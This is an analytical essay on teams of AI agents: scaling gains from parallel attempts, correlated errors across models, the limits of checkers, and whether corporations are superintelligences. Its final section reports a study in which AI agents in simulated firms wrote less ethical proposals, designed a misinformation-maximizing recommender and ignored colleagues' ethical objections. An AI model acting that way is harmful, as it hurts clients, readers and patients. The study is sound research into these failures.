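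If only the best result counts, several agents can improve on one even without communicating. We can calculate the gain in bits by comparing their best result with the distribution of scores one agent might get, assuming no ties. One attempt averages 1.4 bits through luck alone, the best of ten independent attempts averages 4.2, and the best of a hundred averages 7.5. Each doubling of the number of agents adds about one bit. Adding up the hundred agents' individual bits would give 144, about 19 times the correct figure.

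*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharing discoveries adds anything to this. Agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up software for graphics chips. A program scored every attempt. Agents in teams had a forum where they could post what they had tried, but no roles or manager.

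On a task about classifying points in a network, one agent averaged 52.1 points out of 100. The best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. So about 17 points of the team's advantage over a single agent could have come from making ten attempts, and the other 10 from sharing. Longer sessions would have helped much less, because agents improved only from 52.0 to 52.7 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

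With 100 agents, one can also run ten such teams and keep the best result. Wang and colleagues explain why this works with a simple model:

expected best score ≈ average score + spread × aₙ

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and aₙ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a spread of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 82. Teams averaged 79.0 points with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92. The teams' higher average more than makes up for their fewer attempts.

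In the experiment, ten teams of ten beat a hundred independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. On those four tasks, a single team of 100 scored lower than a single team of 64. Agents in a forum copy successful ideas, which helps at first but eventually leaves everyone working on the same approach. However, Wang and colleagues ran only one to five trials at each size above ten, and the forum's index for the largest teams listed only the newest and unread posts. With a better forum, scores might have peaked at a larger team size.

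More information doesn't guarantee a better result either. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each additional agent receives a new piece of a flag. The group's accuracy rose until there were about 16 agents, then fell as the number increased to 128.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than agents working independently. This seems to conflict with the success of lead agents in financial analysis. A likely reason for the difference is that a program already checked every attempt in Wang's tasks, so the manager's checks added little, while the workers had to wait for instructions and couldn't learn from one another.

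### Solving what one agent can't

It's hard to prove that a team can do something one agent never could, since the agent might succeed on its thousandth attempt. The best evidence comes from tasks on which many independent attempts fail. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was to write a computer-checkable proof of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about representing functions as sums of waves. The best of 100 independent agents scored 19 points out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 55. But what a single agent can do depends a lot on its model, since one agent running a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the average Qwen team on this task.

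In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 of the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35 percent), a team of four solved 13 (57 percent), and an organization that worked in phases solved 18 (78 percent). It first explored alternative lines of reasoning, then had a team check each promising answer.

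*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a method that Lattimer and colleagues designed to get agents out of "idea basins". In their study of agents doing automated research, each run tended to keep producing variations on one kind of solution, and different runs got stuck at very different levels. Agents that talk from the start may all end up in the same basin. Keeping them apart at first preserves more ideas, and checking the answers together later helps to find the good ones.

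The test had only 23 problems, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The solve rates also don't show how much of it came from better organization and how much from any extra computing. In another test by Lattimer and colleagues, ten agents could work as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task.

People may not have to design these structures for long. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches management, writes that he had expected managing agents to take careful human design, much like building a company. He now thinks AI can learn to organize work too. That may be true of ordinary projects sooner than of research problems, where even experts don't know in advance how to split up the work.

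A separate checker can also keep a team from accepting a wrong answer. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) describes several attempts to find a general formula for interactions between water waves. In one team, a verifier ran more than 6,000 tests with its own code. It rejected an incorrect change in the fifth round and found another failure in the seventh, and the team's revised formula passed in the eighth. A two-agent team without a verifier never completed its formula, but a single agent found a valid one. The attempts didn't all use the same model, so we can't tell from them which design is best.

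The largest teams so far have worked on famous problems in mathematics. In July 2026, 64 agents running a version of GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks, in less than an hour, according to Enterprise DNA. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a much harder problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and produced a computer-checkable version of the proof.

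OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another, and gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they don't. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

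The speed certainly depended on the number of agents. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, one agent at the same pace would have needed about a century to do the same work. The work used around 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

It's much less clear that the problem needed 10,000 agents, or that they needed to exchange messages. They sent 2.7 million messages, which would be about three an hour for each of 10,000 agents. OpenAI didn't report giving the same model and the same 130 billion tokens to independent agents, or to a hundred teams of a hundred. It also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through, and its staff decided which problem to concentrate on. A single successful run can't show how much the proof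 depended on the number of agents, the model, the shared ideas or the staff's decisions.

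## How many independent agents is a team of similar models worth?

The simplest way to combine many agents' answers is to let them vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that voting can make a group far more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing the right one. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right 2 percent of the time.

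This result, known as the jury theorem, depends heavily on the voters being independent. Suppose that all 101 voters copy one member's answer on a random 80 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 68 percent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 68 percent.

Voters who don't copy each other can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the assumptions of competence and independence are in tension in most such theorems. They conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions.

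### Correcting for correlation

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from one neighborhood, who tend to give similar answers. The statistician Leslie Kish published the standard correction in 1965:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In a team of N members, let ρ be the correlation between any two members' answers. If the answers are independent, averaging them divides the variance by N. If they are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, because each answer partly repeats the others. Dividing N by this factor gives the number of independent members whose average would be equally reliable.

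The voters who copy one another on 80 percent of questions have a correlation of 0.8. Thirty of them are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent voters. Adding more voters can't raise that number above 1/0.8 = 1.25. With a correlation of 0.1, thirty voters would be worth 7.7 and the limit would be 10.

### A scaling law for teams of agents

The limit of 1/ρ assumes that the correlation stays the same as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let it change with team size:

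ρ = c × N^(−β)

A larger c means more correlation at every team size, and a larger β means correlation falls faster as agents join. Substituting this correlation into Kish's formula gives three regimes. The table shows effective team sizes for c = 0.5.

| Regime | β | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sublinear | 0.5 | 4.1 | 17 | 60 |
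| Linear | 1 | 6.9 | 67 | 667 |

When β = 0, the effective size never exceeds 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of agents. When β is 1 or above, it eventually grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the hard ceiling with a model of conformity. In each round of discussion, an agent that disagrees with the team's most common answer sees the answers of k other agents. Each one that gives the common answer has a small probability α of winning the agent over. If nearly all of them give it, the agent holds out against all k with probability (1 − α)^k. After t rounds, the disagreement left is

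1 − ρ after = (1 − ρ before) × (1 − α)^(kt)

Suppose the correlation starts at 0.5, α is 5 percent, and each agent sees four others in each of three rounds. About 54 percent of the disagreement remains, so the correlation rises to 0.73. The equation doesn't include team size, so a bigger team is no less correlated and β is zero. The team could escape the ceiling only if both the initial correlation and the rate of conformity fell toward zero as it grew.

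The model also implies that seeing four agents for one round has the same effect as seeing one agent for four rounds. In tests, such combinations produced similar levels of agreement when there were at least two rounds, but matched less closely when there was only one.

### Debate, second thoughts and noise

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran most of their tests on open Qwen, Llama and Ministral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and repeated some with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Teams of up to 30 agents answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Hard, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice.

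In the debate condition, agents saw one another's answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw its own previous answer presented as a teammate's. In the noise condition, agents saw answers to unrelated questions. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of other agents' ideas from the effect of getting another chance to answer.

The main measure is the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all the agents agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. On MMLU-Hard, 30 debating agents produced an effective 1.12 different answers, hardly more than a single agent. The agents' correlation was already about 0.97 before they saw one another's work, so discussion wasn't the main reason they agreed.

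Discussion mattered more on the word problems, where debating teams of 30 ended up with 1.8 different answers, compared with 6.1 after self-correction and 6.4 after noise. But most of the extra variety was different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right, every condition on all three benchmarks had a hard ceiling of 1.1 to 1.6 effective members.

Debate didn't make the teams more accurate than self-correction did. On the word problems, the vote of 30 agents was right 10 percent of the time before revision, 28 percent after self-correction and 26 percent after debate. Much of the improvement after debate therefore came from reconsidering the question.

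Individual agents did learn from debate. In teams of ten working on the word problems, about 9 percent of answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.5 percent from right to wrong. But agents also converged on wrong answers, and no voting rule can correct an error that every agent makes. On GPQA, all 30 agents agreed on a wrong answer to 48 percent of the questions after debate, compared with 35 percent after self-correction and 11 percent after noise.

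Only mixing model families raised the ceiling. The fitted β stayed at zero, so the mixed teams had a higher ceiling but the same kind of growth, although the paper's abstract describes this as an escape from the hard-ceiling regime. On MMLU-Hard, the fitted ceiling rose from 1.18 to 1.86. The new estimate may be too high, because a mixed team of 30 should have nearly reached it but produced only 1.34 different answers.

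Stronger models aren't necessarily more independent. The 32-billion-parameter model had lower ceilings than the smaller model in its family on all three benchmarks. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, were worth 1.02 agents on MMLU-Hard. But that model was right 87 percent of the time on its own, and agreement does no harm when the shared answer is right.

Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't test teams of frontier models, teams whose agents had tools or different roles, or teams of more than 30 agents. Their results are a good reason to doubt that a hundred copies of a current model would vote much better than five on a short question. The results are much weaker evidence about agents that spend days on a research problem, where each agent may try a different approach and see different results.

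### Different companies, similar mistakes

If copies of one model are nearly redundant, using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

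*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could raise that to at most 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

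Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4 to 6 independent judges on the same tasks. That comparison favors the people somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

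Pairwise correlations can still make a large group look safer than it is. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair remains uncorrelated, yet all three are wrong on one question in four.

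Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. Any method that selects one of the models' answers, including a vote, fails when all the answers are wrong, so it could be right on at most 94.8 percent of these problems.

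Shared errors also matter when one model checks another. If each of two models accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model's error rate p is 20 percent and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36, both models err 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while lowering p to 15 percent instead reduces it to 6.8 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the same activity another way, that share rose slightly. A company choosing a checker may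 therefore do better with a more accurate model than with an unrelated one.

### Same habits, different facts

Agents can be redundant in their actions as well as their answers. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler. Similar habits can also do harm. Agents that shared a system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million jobs.

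These agents started from nearly identical instructions. Copies of one model may be much less redundant if they hold different information, but they have to share what they know. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice and facts held by single members point to the right one.

In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes a town across a bridge or one through a tunnel look better. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is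 blocking the truck. The agents must combine these facts to see that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the best choice.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30 percent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 81 percent of the time. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use the missing facts once another agent mentioned them, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew without asking what else the others knew. More structured communication improved the results considerably.

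People have the same difficulty. On three of these tasks, human groups were right 39 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 60 percent for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups discuss shared information much more than information only one member has.

Newer models may be better at combining what each agent knows. In Anthropic's version, groups of four chose between two options. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models were right between 17 and 36 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time, so even the best groups lost some of the benefit of having members who knew different things.

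### When one right answer is enough

A team that can recognize the right answer needs only one agent to find it, while a team that votes needs the right answer to be common. Suppose each of thirty agents has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, and all those that fail make the same mistake. A vote would almost certainly choose the mistake. But there is a 96 percent chance that at least one agent finds the solution, and a perfect checker would pick it out.

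*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the benefit of repeated attempts can depend on being able to recognize a correct answer. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts, using the software's own tests to recognize a successful fix. On mathematics problems without such a checker, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But choosing an answer by voting or with a model trained to score answers got only about 41 percent right, regardless of the number of attempts.

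Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, separates the two requirements:

chance of success = chance that a correct attempt exists × chance of selecting it if it exists

More attempts raise the first factor, but more slowly when the attempts are correlated. Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems in 27 percent of its attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma 7B, a model from another company, tended to fail on the same problems.

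The second factor depends on the checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 10 percent of attempts are correct, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. Choosing at random among those succeeds 69 percent of the time, and more attempts don't raise that rate. If only 1 percent of attempts are correct, the success rate falls to 17 percent. A checker that seems reliable on easy problems can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 60 to 69 percent, but the share where the system selected a correct answer stayed at 38 percent.

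Language models used as checkers can also make the same mistakes as one another. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A program that checks formal proofs doesn't share the models' misconceptions, so with such a checker, another agent is worth adding whenever it might succeed where all the others have failed.

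## Are corporations superintelligences?

Boeing can design a modern airliner, which no single engineer could do. Some people therefore answer warnings about superintelligent AI (AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every field) by saying that we already live with superhuman minds in the form of corporations. People who accept the comparison draw very different conclusions from it.

### What people use the comparison for

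The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that large corporations are literally intelligent artificial creatures. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A large corporation fits, since it has goals and plans, and it stores knowledge in its databases and its employees' skills. It is also distinct from even its most powerful members. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same genus but doesn't call any of them superintelligent. He thinks they lack imagination and have to rely on people like Jobs to picture a product that doesn't exist yet.

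In *Emergences* (2019), the inventor and computer scientist Daniel Hillis says he thinks corporations and nation states are already superintelligent in some respects, and that their goals differ from those of their founders and customers. For instance, a corporation can follow the details of bills in Congress in a way that no individual can. Hillis adds that Ashby's law makes it impossible for individuals to control anything so complex. That doesn't follow, because a court can dissolve a company without having a separate response to everything its employees might do.

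Other writers use corporations to show what misaligned goals do. The science fiction novelist Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls them "very old, very slow AIs". He sees them as an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means. A brewery and an insurer sell different things, but both need revenue to avoid bankruptcy, and both may try to change the law to increase it.

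In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses an imaginary AI that covers the Earth with strawberry fields because its job is to pick strawberries. He finds it odd that such a clever machine never considers whether this is a good idea. He thinks corporations have the same defect, because capitalism doesn't reward managers for considering whether what they are doing is a good idea. He concludes that Silicon Valley's fears of superintelligence reflect its own way of doing business rather than a real threat.

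The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the likeness between corporations and AI, but compares Chiang's conclusion to saying that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build one on Earth. Alexander is right, because if corporations neglect whatever they have no incentive to care about, that gives us, if anything, a reason to expect a powerful AI to do the same.

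The comparison can also be reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that a world of machine-run corporations would be much like ours, with cheaper goods and more leisure, because the machines would have to support themselves under the same rules. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that people became healthier as corporations and states grew. Hillis (2015) had been less relaxed in *I Think, Therefore AI*, where he expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so". Gopnik's observation is about organizations staffed by people, so it applies to superintelligence only if a superintelligence would have similar abilities and limits.

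### Three ways to be superintelligent

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is best at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that are beyond other animals.

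Firms come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

The wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, which requires performance that vastly exceeds that of "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. No existing firm can meet this definition, because each is itself a current cognitive system. Boeing might have qualified by the standards of 1700. Whether firms are superintelligences therefore depends partly on where we put the threshold, and it is more useful to ask what they do better than a person and what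 they don't.

One weakness of corporations is their limited versatility. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* says that organizations have preferences and a lot of optimization power, but reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher, that they are less versatile than people. Boeing, for example, has never written a good novel, and if it hired a novelist to write one, the novel would be about as good as the novelist's own work.

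### The Arbital reply

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* generalizes this point. Firms far outperform any individual on work that can be divided among many people, such as designing Boeing's best airliner. But when the work can't be divided, a firm can do little better than pick its best person. If Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player but would still have lost to the world champion.

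Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates the limit with a toy model in which the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a firm always uses the best idea anyone has. The best idea averages about 150 with a hundred people, only about 165 with a thousand, and only about 228 with all eight billion people on Earth.

Even this overstates what firms can do. Colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to recognize the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that helped it win but that a commentator took for a mistake. A company playing Go might well have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

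Speed doesn't add up across people either. Miles compares a firm to a disk sent by post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. A firm can do far more work in a year than one person, but when each step depends on the last, it can't finish faster than its members can take the steps. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can keep corporations under control.

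Arbital argues that strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so firms often plan worse than their smartest employee. A comment under AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* offers some evidence. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long considered a mistake. Such cases show that firms make mistakes outsiders can see, but not that any particular employee would have run the firm better, since an employee who was right about one policy may have been wrong about the next.

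A firm also cannot redesign its employees' brains. An AI that improves its own algorithms might get better at improving them, while a firm that tries to improve itself often only adds bureaucracy. Arbital notes that very few firms even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the answers embarrass managers.

Finally, the people in a firm have their own interests. An executive may refuse to commit a profitable crime for fear of prison. Even a tobacco company's staff would object to a plan to turn everyone into paperclips, whereas the AI in a well-known thought experiment does this because it values only paperclips. Arbital therefore rejects both the inference that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation and the claim that corporations are the real danger.

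### Kasparov against the World

Arbital's other example of work that doesn't divide well is a chess game. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side made one move every two days, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four young players recommended moves, and participants argued about them on a public forum, which Kasparov could read.

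One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the World's most influential analyst. Her suggestion for the tenth move led to a position that was new to chess theory, and the World held its own for a long time. Krush's recommendation for the 58th move didn't appear in time, and the voters chose a different one. The World resigned in October, after 62 moves. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

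50,000 people couldn't beat one exceptional player, while a smaller number of engineers can design an aircraft that no individual could. But Kasparov wasn't on the World's team, so the game doesn't show that a group plans worse than its own best member. Testing that would require comparing the World with Krush or another strong participant playing alone, and the World probably did better than any of them would have. Majority voting is also a poor way to run a chess team. A sensible firm would let its best player decide and have everyone else look for flaws in the plan.

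### States, science and good procedures

Arbital's reply is about corporations, which have to deal with governments, rivals and public opinion. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) groups states with corporations and AIs as things to which people have given control of their lives. States have fewer restraints than corporations. They write their own laws, and some have killed millions of their own citizens. So even if superintelligence were no worse than the most dangerous human organizations, that would be little comfort. But states also consist of people, so they have the same limits as corporations on speed and on the quality of ideas.

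Science is a harder case because it has had centuries to develop. Einstein did what ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't have done, but he used geometry that mathematicians had developed over the previous decades. No genius starting from nothing could work out modern physics in one lifetime. Science also slowly improves how its members think by teaching them calculus and statistics.

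A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argues that science has gained almost nothing from having more scientists. By their count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose about as much. This count is weak evidence because people can remember only so many great discoveries, so lists of them stay roughly the same length however much scientists discover. Another commenter points out that easy discoveries come first, and describes how experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, went from fairly simple to "insanely hard" within a few years.

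The reply also underestimates how much procedures help firms. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can respond as fast as anyone could, because the company has already spent months or years working out who should be there and what they should do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked after Hillis's talk that the East India Company taught its clerks to write and calculate the same way, so that one could replace another anywhere in its operations. Boeing greatly reduced the number of design changes when it reorganized for the 777, without making any engineer smarter.

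A commenter on AISafety.info's article suggests that ordinary minds, organized cleverly enough, could emulate a greater one, and nobody has proved otherwise. But people would still have to exchange ideas by talking and writing, and a procedure helps only in situations that somebody foresaw. Most firms also have little time to perfect their procedures. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20.

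### Do groups have a general ability?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the basis for the idea of general intelligence. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported the same pattern in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores.

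This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the smartest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

But in three studies with 312 people, published in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' own IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that taking turns made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed data from several earlier studies, including Woolley's, and concluded that the data gave little support to a general factor.

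Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others responded in 2021 with a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Because Woolley was involved, this wasn't an independent check, but the sample was far larger than the critics' samples. The factor is probably real, but researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from having clever members.

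The factor compares groups with other groups, not with individuals. AI Impacts summarizes older experiments that compared groups with individuals, in which groups usually did better. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but four people did no better than two. These were small groups doing short tasks, so we can't infer from them how intelligent a company with 10,000 employees is.

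### When the staff are AIs

Most of the limits on Arbital's list exist because employees are human. Hiring more people doesn't shorten the steps that have to happen in sequence, but replacing the staff with workers who think ten times as fast makes the whole job ten times as fast. A company can also improve all its AI agents at once by improving the model behind them, which no human firm can do with its employees' brains.

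Copying an AI helps less than it seems to. Today's agents overwrite one another's files and tend to make the same mistakes, unlike the perfectly coordinated copies in Arbital's hypothetical. A hundred copies of the best strategist can examine more plans than one can, but they may all overlook the same flaw. For hard strategic decisions, a better model would probably help more than more copies. If that model were better than any human strategist, the company's superintelligence would come mainly from its individual members.

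Replacing employees also removes people who might refuse an instruction. Hillis notes that employees could once quietly ignore a senseless or unkind company policy, which is harder now that software applies it. AI agents could take over this role if their developers train them to object to harmful requests. But an agent that objects when it works alone may not object when it works as part of an organization.

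In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 12 jobs both to single agents and to simulated firms. In ten of the jobs, a consultancy of AI managers, specialists and interns wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these jobs on American regulators' actions against companies, such as a lender accused of discrimination. In the other two, a software team built a program, in one case to recommend news articles and in the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The harmful choice was often more profitable, because false stories drew more readers and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

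AI judges scored the consultants' proposals for business value and ethics, using the principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, the firms scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics.

Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but that explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap between single agents and firms. On a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the firms' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

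Transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did them without considering how the whole proposal would affect people, while a single agent had the entire problem in front of it. Second, objections didn't spread, because when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and later stopped writing to them. In one software project, an agent designed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a colleague approved it even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

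The table shows how many points higher or lower the firms scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 100, with Opus 4.1 and with the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News recommendations | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

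The newer model nearly closed the gap in consulting and sepsis treatment but not in news, where single agents and firms became more ethical by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, like Opus 4.1, while two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. With one of them, GPT-5-mini, firms were much less effective than single agents, partly because the agents couldn't format emails correctly. The structure of the firm mattered less than the model. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on how they were organized.

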